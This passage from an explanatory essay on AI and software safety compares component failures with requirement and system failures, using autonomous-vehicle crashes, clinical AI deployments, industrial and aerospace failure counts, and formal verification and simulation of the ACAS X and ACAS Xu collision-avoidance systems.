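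This crash involved both a poor learned component and an unsafe system. Uber knew its software was unfinished and would make mistakes, so the safety of the tests depended on what happened after a mistake. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. The newer software also predicted that she would cross the road, so the simulation does not show that a better classifier alone would have saved her.

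### The Cruise robotaxi

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet and causing severe injuries, as Fortune (2024) reported. She survived.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided. The other car threw her into the taxi's path, and the taxi hit her. The taxi's software then misclassified this impact as a side collision, so the taxi pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi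 struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, this happened because the software lost track of where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about the taxi's own position.

Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash. As on the 737 MAX, a reasonable response to one situation became dangerous when the system acted on false information. The taxi had tracked a pedestrian until moments before the impact, and a rule that kept it still until it had located her would have prevented the dragging even if it had misclassified the collision. Better collision software would also have helped, but engineers cannot expect it to classify every unusual impact correctly.

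The evidence is weaker than in the Tempe case because it comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his own analysis on them. He describes one as a legal report about who knew what and the other as a redacted technical study. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which errors came from trained networks and which from hand-written rules. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm behind the legal report, has both Cruise and General Motors as clients.

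Regulators who depend on a company's account cannot respond to a hazard that the account leaves out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the taxis' driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise has acknowledged that one of the department's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Two crashes with hands-free Fords

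In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles on American highways at night while their drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving mode. BlueCruise steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In San Antonio on 24 February, one of the cars hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane and killed its driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, the other hit a car that had stopped behind a disabled one, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. Neither Ford braked or steered away. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains why in unusual detail.

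Camera software of this kind usually relies on trained networks, but some of the most important limits were rules that Ford's engineers had chosen. Above 65 miles an hour, the cruise control did not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Both cars were going faster than that, at about 75 and 72 miles an hour, so the cruise control did what its designers intended. Hands-free mode was available up to 80 miles an hour, so between 65 and 80 the car could drive without the driver's hands on the wheel while its cruise control would not respond to a stopped vehicle ahead. The owner's manual did not mention the 65-mile-an-hour limit.

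Ford set the limit because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason is dangerous on a highway. Suppose that a car encounters a stopped vehicle in its lane once in 10,000 miles, passes two signs or bridges a mile, and mistakes one in 1,000 of these for a vehicle. Over 10,000 miles, the number of false alarms would be:

10,000 × 2 ÷ 1,000 = 20

The car would then brake for nothing 20 times for every time it braked for a real obstacle. These figures are invented, but they show why designers may decide to ignore a component's warnings even when some are correct. Uber had delayed braking for the same reason. In both cases the component's unreliability led engineers to choose an unsafe rule. A more accurate component would remove the reason for the rule, but it would prevent crashes only if the engineers also changed the rule.

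Ford's separate emergency braking system had no such speed limit, but Ford told investigators that it did not expect the system to reliably identify a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. Standard tests with a stationary vehicle went no faster than about 50 miles an hour. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before the impact, but the system's confidence was too low to trigger braking. The NTSB concluded that both crash situations were probably beyond this equipment's capabilities.

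The remaining safeguard was the driver, whom a camera on the steering column was supposed to keep attentive. The system gave an alert after the driver looked away from the road for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could in principle look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. At 75 miles an hour, the car would travel about 540 feet between glances. The San Antonio driver, who was following directions to a charging station on the car's screen, came close to this. He received two alerts in the last 30 seconds but looked away for 14 to 20 of those seconds. In the last five seconds, the system classified him as attentive while he looked mostly at the screen.

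In the Philadelphia crash, Ford's driver-monitoring system recorded that the driver was looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before impact. A picture taken two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position in the same type of car, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windshield whenever he looked at a phone there. The software failed as a component if Ford required it to detect attention, but it may have worked correctly if Ford required it only to detect gaze direction.

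The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and travelling about 27 miles an hour over the limit in a work zone. The board also found faults in the system that did not depend on the driver. Ford let people use hands-free mode with emergency braking switched off and without the function that adjusts the car's speed to the speed limit. That function also allowed speeds up to 20 miles an hour above the limit. The board asked Ford to change these rules in new cars and to make the monitoring system count repeated short glances away from the road.

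### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find the damage early. In Thailand, nurses photograph patients' eyes in local clinics and send the pictures to specialists, who can take weeks to reply. Google trained a neural network that could read the pictures within minutes. In a 2019 comparison on about 25,000 pictures from Thailand's national programme, the network detected 97 percent of the cases that needed referral, against 74 percent for the programme's human graders. The network and the graders both produced few false alarms.

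Emma Beede and colleagues, most of them at Google, interviewed nurses and observed their work at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). The designers had made the system reject pictures of patients' eyes that were not clear enough to read reliably. In its first six months of use, it rejected 21 percent of the 1,838 pictures it received. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, and some nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a picture they considered readable.

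The clinics' procedure required patients whose pictures were rejected to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital. The rejections were correct by the network's specification, but they sent healthy people on unnecessary trips. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because each picture had to reach Google's servers. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study to spare them an unnecessary journey.

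The cost of the rejections can be large compared with the cost of the network's mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 patients come for screening, 100 of them need treatment, and the network rejects the pictures of 21 percent. Suppose that it detects 91 percent of the sick patients among the rest and wrongly refers 5 percent of the healthy ones. The referrals are then:

Rejected pictures: 1,000 × 0.21 = 210

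Pictures that the network read: 79 × 0.91 + 711 × 0.05 ≈ 107

About two thirds of all referrals would come from rejected pictures. A more accurate network would barely change that number, but darker rooms, better cameras or a second attempt by a trained photographer could greatly reduce it.

Nobody would have opened an accident investigation into these clinics, because patients lost time and money but there was no single harmful event. Researchers in a clinic can count all the pictures, including those that caused no trouble, and can see the workarounds that staff never report. But staff may behave differently when watched, and 11 clinics cannot represent every health service. Observers are also unlikely to witness a rare fatal event, for which a detailed crash record is much better evidence.

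A later trial led by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, published in 2022, followed more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai sites. The network detected about 91 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with about 85 percent for retina specialists. The network thus remained accurate in real clinics, and the difficulties that Beede and colleagues observed came from the images, the internet connections and the referral procedure.

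### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis prediction tool that many American hospitals adopted shows the opposite pattern. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. The model was a statistical formula with weights learned from patient records, much simpler than a neural network.

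In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on past records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, but the researchers found 63 percent.

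At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of the total, and only 843 of these involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 cases:

Share of sepsis cases found: 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33 percent

Share of alerts that were correct: 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12 percent

It also added little to what doctors already knew, because only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis that doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

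This is mainly a component problem. If the model flags the wrong patients, a clearer alert or a faster response team only helps the hospital act on bad advice more efficiently. But hospitals had installed the model without checking whether Epic's figures held for their own patients. A check on old records like the one in Michigan would have exposed the weakness before any doctor saw an alert. The researchers compared scores with records, so they measured the model's accuracy, not its effect on patients' health.

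### AI advice in Nairobi clinics

The strongest evidence that deployment can change the result comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), which compared clinicians with and without an AI tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool, AI Consult, used an OpenAI language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It showed a green signal if it found no problem, yellow for minor advice, and red for a possibly serious mistake. Clinicians had to look at red warnings but could reject the advice.

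Researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Independent doctors then reviewed a sample of more than 5,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

The tool had this effect only after an introductory period. During that period, clinicians who could see the warnings ended 35 to 40 percent of visits with a red signal still showing, about the same share as clinicians who could not see them. Penda then appointed colleagues to help clinicians use the tool, gave clinicians feedback on how they responded to its warnings, and rewarded good use. The share fell to about 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed much the same among the others. Korom and colleagues attribute the improvement to this support and to how well the tool fitted into the visit. Because they did not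 randomly assign the support, other changes during those weeks may have contributed.

The number of red signals could also have fallen because clinicians learned to avoid triggering them without treating patients better. The independent review partly addresses this concern, because its doctors judged the visits themselves. But OpenAI staff helped run the study of their own company's model, and the benefit to patients is uncertain. At follow-up, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance.

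## How often the system rather than the component is at fault

MCAS worked as specified and contributed to two disasters, while Epic's sepsis model performed badly at its own task. Finding out which pattern is more common requires sorting many failures by cause. The main attempts to do this cover conventional software and control systems, not machine learning, and most of them trace a large share of the failures to the requirements engineers set for the software.

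### Mistakes in what engineers asked for

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, analysed incidents in which industrial control systems had gone wrong. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the analysis unchanged from its 1995 first edition. The analysts gave each incident a primary cause, named after the phase of the system's life in which the mistake was made. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the percentages for all 34 incidents, and the numbers in the last column are calculated from them.

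| Phase | Share of incidents | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44 percent | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20 percent | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15 percent | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15 percent | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6 percent | 2 |

The first row comes close to the definition of a system accident. The second row probably includes cases like the railway that speeds up its trains, but also modifications that somebody carried out badly. If all of the second row is counted with the first, the system was at fault in 22 of the 34 incidents. The third row probably holds most of the ordinary component failures, and the other seven incidents could be either system accidents or component failures.

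The sample is small, at 34 incidents, and HSE did not choose it at random. To raise awareness, it picked cases with obvious defects that people could have prevented. A missing line in a specification looks obvious afterwards, so this selection may have inflated the figure in the first row.

Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a better sample in her 1993 paper, made up of 87 software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo that testers had found before launch and classed as safety-related. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog summary of her paper, she traced each error from what was wrong with the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that made the mistake likely.

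At the first step, 52 percent of the Voyager errors and 47 percent of the Galileo errors were "behavioural faults", in which the software did not follow its functional requirements. By that measure alone, about half of the errors were component failures. At the second step, Lutz found that the main reason for these faults was that people had not recognised or understood the requirements. At the third, she found missing requirements in nearly half of the errors of this kind. Those errors were faults in the specification, because software cannot break a requirement that nobody has written. In the others, a requirement presumably existed and the developers misread it or found it too vague to follow.

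Lutz also compared these errors with ones that did not affect safety, and found that the safety-related errors more often came from inadequate requirements and the others more often from the design phase. When software interacted wrongly with another part of the spacecraft, the cause was overwhelmingly poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers, rather than within a team. Her figures support the view that dangerous errors tend to start with the requirements, but they do not show that the software usually met its requirements.

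Testers caught these errors before any caused an accident, and errors that survive testing may be different. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) argues that engineers of complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

Leveson (2020) writes in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She says she has seen hundreds of them over 40 years, and that none involved programmers wrongly implementing requirements that were correct, complete and safe. The computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had spent years on methods for proving programs correct, similarly said in a 1996 talk that failures had nearly always come from inadequate analysis of requirements or inadequate management.

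These are the judgements of two very experienced people, but they are not counts that others can repeat. Leveson's column describes three accidents but doesn't list the others or give a rule for classifying them. She adds that when others blame the program's logic, she always traces the flaw to missing or inadequate requirements. If an analyst can always say that another requirement was needed, almost no accident can count against the claim. The sceptic makes the opposite argument in the same way, by treating every system accident as a component's failure to meet some unwritten requirement.

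### Mistakes in the code

In a more recent count, the component seems to be at fault more often than the system. In the NASA study *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, Prokop (2023) examined 47 incidents since 1962 in which software behaved unexpectedly and different software might have changed the outcome. More than half involved spacecraft, and a few came from medicine and commerce. Prokop placed the error in the code or logic in 29 incidents (62 percent), in stored data in 7, in sensor input in 7, and in operator commands in 4.

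The 62 percent includes missing requirements as well as programming mistakes. Prokop notes that one could argue the software performed exactly as programmed in all 47 cases, and she leaves the question of why people programmed it that way to later research. She also considered whether extra code could have prevented each incident. In her abstract she gives the share that it could have prevented as 30 percent, but her incident table lists 17 such cases, or 36 percent.

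In the remaining 18 incidents in the table, or 38 percent, the error was in the code or logic and extra code would not have helped. These are the best candidates for ordinary programming mistakes. They include the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, but also Ariane 5, which failed because old software was reused on a new rocket. The 38 percent is only a rough guide, since wrong code may correctly implement a wrong requirement.

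Other categories may also include programming mistakes. Prokop lists the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter under data. According to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a blog summary of research by Leveson, the spacecraft was lost because somebody used imperial instead of metric units when coding the trajectory models. Unless the specification called for imperial units, the program violated it. Leveson could answer that the project should have required a check on the units, but then her "none" is true only because of how she classifies accidents.

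### One landing, several codes

An accident at Warsaw in 1993 shows how much depends on the person classifying the cause. An Airbus A320 had a conventional interlock to stop the pilots from using reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft on the runway, while they were still in the air. In Jackson's simplified account in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), the software was required to block reverse thrust unless it was receiving pulses from turning wheels. The aircraft slid on a film of rainwater, so its wheels did not turn. The software blocked reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

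An analyst who compares the software with its written requirement will find that it worked, and will code a specification error or a system accident. Another may say that the real requirement was to block reverse thrust only in the air, so the software failed because the aircraft was on the ground. This analyst will code a component failure. Under Prokop's scheme, the same landing could count as a sensor input error, because the wheels gave a misleading signal, or as a logic error, because the software had no other way to detect that the aircraft had landed. An analyst who treats the whole airport as the system might start with the water on the runway.

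Jackson recommends stating a critical property in terms of its effect in the world, which here means being on the ground rather than receiving pulses. The designers might then have questioned whether the two were equivalent. The advice also changes how a coder would classify the accident, from a system fault to a component fault, because the software satisfies the requirement about pulses but violates the one about being on the ground.

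Published analyses disagree in just this way:

| Accident | Prokop's code | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Code or logic | Bloomfield and Rushby list it as a system failure |
| Mars Polar Lander | Sensor input | Leveson describes an interaction between parts that worked |
| 737 MAX | Sensor input, and an "unknown-unknown" | Indonesian investigators believe that more thorough analysis would have exposed the flaw |

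An "unknown-unknown" is something that a project could not have discovered with reasonable effort. Applying that label to the 737 MAX is generous, since Boeing knew that angle-of-attack sensors had failed on older 737s. Prokop herself calls the category highly subjective.

### Failures that nobody records

Even a perfectly coded list of accidents lacks a denominator, the number of similar systems that ran without trouble. Suppose that investigators find a poor specification behind 44 percent of incidents. If 44 percent of the control systems that never had an incident have equally poor specifications, then a poor specification does not distinguish a dangerous system from a safe one. If only 5 percent of them do, the odds of an incident are much higher with a poor specification, by a factor of:

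(44 ÷ 56) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) ≈ 15

The HSE figures include only systems that had incidents. An investigator may be right that a poor specification caused a particular incident, but nobody can tell from these figures how much a better specification would reduce the danger in other systems.

Researchers have better data on road accidents than on software failures. Jackson explained in 2009 that the US government recorded every fatal road accident, then about 40,000 a year, and how particular vehicle models fared in crashes, so researchers could relate risk to design. No agency was responsible for investigating software failures or recording the deaths they caused. The US Food and Drug Administration recorded 30,000 deaths and 600,000 injuries from medical device failures in the 20 years before 2005, but it is unclear how many involved software. Jackson cites an estimate that users report perhaps only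 one device failure in 40.

If people report some kinds of failure more often than others, the shares can be badly wrong. Suppose that a database holds 60 system accidents and 40 component failures. Suppose also that every system accident reached the database, because such accidents attract more attention, but only one component failure in 40 did. The true number of component failures is then 1,600, and the system accidents' share of the total falls from 60 percent to:

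60 ÷ (60 + 1,600) ≈ 4 percent

Those reporting rates are an extreme assumption, and poor investigations can distort the shares in the other direction. In her research on spacecraft accidents, Leveson found several official reports that implicated the software although the investigators had never examined its development. Anyone who classifies an accident from such a report will probably record "software error" without learning whether the requirement was wrong.

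Sometimes the evidence does not survive. Airliners must carry recorders for flight data and cockpit sound, but Holloway and Johnson report in *Reducing Our Ignorance* that even commercial aviation has no agreement on what software should save for investigators. Some onboard systems save enough data to reconstruct the state of the computers at the time of an accident, and others do not.

### The case that AI mostly performs badly

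These counts could all be right about conventional software and still mislead people about AI. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji et al., 2022) argued that many deployed AI systems do not work. If so, it is premature to worry about reliable AI components in badly designed systems, because the components themselves are often unreliable. Epic's sepsis model is a good example of a deployed system that does not work.

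Bloomfield and Rushby's position is especially good evidence for this view because they take system failures seriously but still concentrate on failures of the AI components themselves. They do so because they consider current components so unreliable, and they want engineers to plan for the component to fail.

The strongest argument on this side is about testing. Aerospace engineers check software very thoroughly against its specification, which removes programming mistakes but does little about a bad specification. Suppose that a project starts with 1,000 programming mistakes and 100 dangerous requirements, and that checking removes 99 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second:

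Programming mistakes left: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

Dangerous requirements left: 100 × 0.80 = 80

Dangerous requirements then account for 80 of the 90 remaining flaws, or 89 percent. If the component is instead a trained network, and the weaker checks available for it remove only half of the 1,000 mistakes, 500 mistakes remain and the requirements' share drops to 14 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how Leveson's conclusion could be right for the accidents she has seen and still be unreliable for learned components.

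However, a flaw in a component need not lead to an accident. The more often a component fails, the more the outcome depends on the rest of the system, as in the Tempe crash. So even if poor performance causes most errors in AI systems, it may not be the only cause of most accidents, or the easiest one to fix.

People who sort AI incidents by cause face the same difficulties as those who made the older counts, and often have less evidence. When a system has no written specification, they have to decide what its makers should have wanted it to do. Companies may also redact the technical details, as Cruise did.

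## Proof and simulation of collision avoidance software

Counts of past failures show that requirements are often at fault. To find a bad requirement in collision avoidance software before an aircraft flies with it, engineers can simulate millions of encounters and count the collisions, or prove mathematically that no collision is possible under stated assumptions. Researchers have done both for ACAS X, the family of systems meant to succeed TCAS.

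ACAS X is mostly a computed decision table, not a learned component, although MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, an exhibit page on MIT Lincoln Laboratory's work, calls it machine learning. The page lists versions for large unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu), small unmanned aircraft and helicopters. For ACAS Xu, researchers also trained neural networks, which are learned components, to replace the table. ACAS Xa, the airliner version, was not yet in airline service in January 2025.

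### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

TCAS extends each aircraft's path in a straight line and assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds with a standard climb or descent. ACAS X instead accounts for many possible paths and pilot responses. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how engineers at Lincoln Laboratory assigned probabilities to the ways aircraft move and pilots respond. The engineers then set a large penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also set a small penalty for each alert and further penalties for reversing or strengthening an advisory.

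The computer finds the cheapest advisory for every situation by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of the possible collision and works backwards one second at a time. The formula is that of an ordinary decision table with a countdown added:

*J*₀(*s*) = the cost of a collision if the aircraft are too close in situation *s*, and otherwise 0

*J*ₖ(*s*) = min [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *J*ₖ₋₁(*s′*) ]

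Here *J*ₖ(*s*) is the lowest expected cost when *k* seconds remain, and *J*ₖ₋₁(*s′*) is the cost already calculated for the situation one second later. The immediate cost *c* is zero for staying silent, and *P* is the probability of each next situation.

Suppose that a collision costs 10,000 points and an alert costs 100. In some situation, the chance of a collision is 2 percent without an alert and 0.1 percent with a "climb" advisory. If there is no later chance to act, the expected costs are:

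No alert: 0.02 × 10,000 = 200

Climb: 100 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 110

The table would contain "climb". If the chance without an alert were only 0.5 percent, the penalty would be 50 points for silence and 100 for even a perfect advisory, so the table would contain no alert. By choosing the penalties, designers decide how high the risk must be before the system issues an alert.

The real calculation covered up to 10 million situations and took about 10 minutes on an ordinary computer. In flight, ACAS X estimates the aircraft's positions once a second and looks up the best advisory in the resulting table, allowing for sensor uncertainty. Some entries in the table surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it can be best to wait briefly to see which one ends up higher, because an immediate alert might send the pilot the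 wrong way.

In early simulations, the prototype had a risk ratio of 0.048 against 0.090 for TCAS, nearly halving the remaining collision risk. It also issued 56 percent fewer advisories when aircraft intentionally passed 500 feet apart vertically. The later FAA studies that the NTSB cited found a smaller safety gain but a larger reduction in alerts.

A correctly calculated table can still give poor advice if the model behind it is wrong. Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond. Under that model, the best policy is never to alert in the last five seconds before a collision, although a quick pilot could still escape. The real model includes a wide range of delays, but the engineers had left out approaches to closely spaced parallel runways because these are dangerous only when somebody makes a mistake. In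 simulations of these approaches, the prototype issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third.

### Safe and safeable advisories

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, checked the table against an independent standard. They call an advisory safe if no pilot response within the permitted limits can ever lead to a near mid-air collision. They assume that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed and that neither aircraft changes its horizontal course or speed. They also assume that the pilot starts to obey within a set delay and accelerates at no less than a set rate. For a first advisory, the designers use a delay of five seconds and an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared.

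Consider "climb at 1,500 feet a minute", which is 25 feet per second. Starting from level flight, the slowest permitted climb takes about three seconds to reach that speed. After *t* seconds of climbing, the aircraft has then gained:

25 × *t* − 39 feet

The pilot may climb faster but not more slowly, so every permitted path lies on or above this one. If the other aircraft is flying level at the starting height, the gap exceeds 100 feet after 5.6 seconds, or after 10.6 seconds if the pilot stays level during a five-second delay. The aircraft over Überlingen closed on each other at 660 knots. At that speed, and with the delay, the advisory is safe if the aircraft are more than about two nautical miles apart when it sounds. The full analysis is stricter, because it allows the pilot to drift up or down during the delay.

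The researchers turned this reasoning into formulas for each advisory and proved them with KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems. They showed that if every advisory satisfies its formula when ACAS X issues it, no near mid-air collision can happen in the model, even if the advisory changes many times. They then tested a development version of the table at all 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advisory it stored, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

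A counterexample was a situation where the table's advisory failed its formula although another available advisory passed. About 15 billion of the roughly 196 billion situations with no advisory yet in force were counterexamples, or about 8 percent. Most of these are less alarming than they sound because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory such as "do not climb" and strengthens it only if the danger grows, so the first advisory does not need to be safe forever.

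The researchers therefore defined a weaker standard, "safeable", for advisories that a later advisory can still correct in time. The table had between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples to this standard (0.005 to 0.14 percent of all combinations), depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In about another 2 percent of combinations, no available advisory met the standard. The formulas are conservative, so some counterexamples pose no danger.

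These counterexamples need not be calculation errors. The table minimises an average cost, which can favour giving no alert even when there is a small chance of collision. Designers who want different advice have to change the costs or the model, because calculating the table more precisely would give the same result.

Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because they checked only the stored entries, and ACAS X interpolates between them. Their figures describe a version in development, not the current system. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the proofs by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may change course. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the original safety proof over to an equivalent formula without starting again, which helps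 engineers who keep revising a design.

### From a table to neural networks

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft to turn rather than climb or descend. Its five possible advisories are clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the system's lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

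Each network handles one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. It scores each advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. These networks have an exact specification, which is to reproduce the table, whereas a pedestrian detector is specified only by examples.

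Testing cannot cover every input, because the inputs vary continuously. Katz and colleagues instead used the networks' simple structure. Each of a network's 300 internal nodes adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once an analyst fixes which nodes are at zero, the whole network is a set of linear equations. The analyst can then use the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, to check whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero nodes, or about 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to try.

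Their program, Reluplex, lets nodes temporarily break their rule while it searches, and repairs them one by one. It splits the problem into cases only when repairs keep failing, and splitting about a tenth of the nodes often settled the rest. If the search finds no forbidden output, the property holds for every input in the range. The researchers checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
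|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when a much slower aircraft is far away | 45 | Held for 41, and time ran out on 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst score in that case | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| No "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Held |
| The same when the aircraft ahead is slower and moving away | 42 | Held |
| Four properties about the advice in one region, such as "strong right" for a near aircraft approaching from the left | 1 each | Held |
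| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Time ran out |
| After "weak left" with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

The researchers judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The last failure was a real disagreement with the table, and they planned to correct it by retraining. They also warned that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic prevent the proofs from being fully rigorous.

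In 2017, Reluplex greatly increased the size of network that such methods could handle, and it still influences newer tools. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on it for convolutional networks, which are often used to analyse images.

Proving a property may do little to prevent a collision. The third property in the table covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. They are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from colliding. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. The aircraft could collide in every such encounter even if the network satisfied the property.

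### A turn into the other aircraft's path

To find out whether the networks prevent collisions, an analyst has to study the closed loop, which consists of the networks, the aircraft they steer, and the inputs that result. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) does this under assumptions that favour the system. It assumes that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory instantly, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

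They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid and divided all the situations in which the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other into 1.27 million groups. From each group, they worked backwards second by second, keeping only earlier situations in which the networks would have given the advisory that led there. If the chain reached a point where the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, outside the system's range, they had found a complete path to a collision. They then replayed that path with the original networks and no rounding.

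The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft flying at 68 knots had a 652-knot aircraft behind it at the same height:

| Seconds | Distance in feet | Advisory | Total turn to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | None, because the other aircraft is out of range | 0° |
| 7 | 54,540 | Weak right | 0° |
| 30 | 31,859 | Weak right | 34.5° |
| 54 | 7,604 | Strong right | 70.5° |
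| 61 | 254 | Strong right | 88.5° |

If the slow aircraft had kept flying straight, the starting positions and speeds imply that the fast one would have crossed behind it and passed about 4,300 feet away on its right. The networks turned the slow aircraft right, back towards the fast one's path. Each turn changed the inputs for the next second, and the networks advised another right turn for almost every new input. The bias towards repeating an advisory may have contributed to this.

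This collision does not contradict any of the ten Reluplex results. Each result covers the output for a single input within a stated range, and no moment of this encounter lies in the range of a property that held or failed. One property nearly applies to the first right turn. Katz and colleagues describe it as requiring the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is sufficiently far away, and they proved it for the same network that ordered the turn. The other aircraft was nine nautical miles away at that point, and its distance, direction and speed were all within the proved range. But the proof applied only if the two aircraft's headings were within about 0.3 degrees of directly opposite, and in the tail chase they differed by 17 degrees.

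Bak and Tran do not report what the original table would have advised in this encounter. If the table also contained right turns, the networks reproduced it correctly and the error was in the table. If not, the networks violated their specification in a region nobody had checked.

Another of their collisions more clearly resulted from a design error. A 660-knot aircraft approached an 83-knot one, and the networks ordered a turn as soon as the distance fell below 10 nautical miles, but the slow aircraft could not get out of the way in time. The designers had given the system too short a range for these speeds, so imitating the table more accurately would not have helped. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, which would probably require retraining.

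A third collision probably came from the way engineers had encoded the inputs. They measured the direction to the other aircraft from −180 to 180 degrees, so an aircraft directly behind could be at either −180 or 180. As the other aircraft passed directly behind, the input jumped from one end of the scale to the other. The advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision.

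The same method also proved, in about half an hour, that the system with rounded inputs was safe when the protected aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof does not cover the original networks, which do not round their inputs, so engineers who want to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. With the original networks, a collision occurred at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

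These results concern an early prototype, and they are not evidence that any ACAS Xu now in use has the same flaws.

### Why simulation missed these cases

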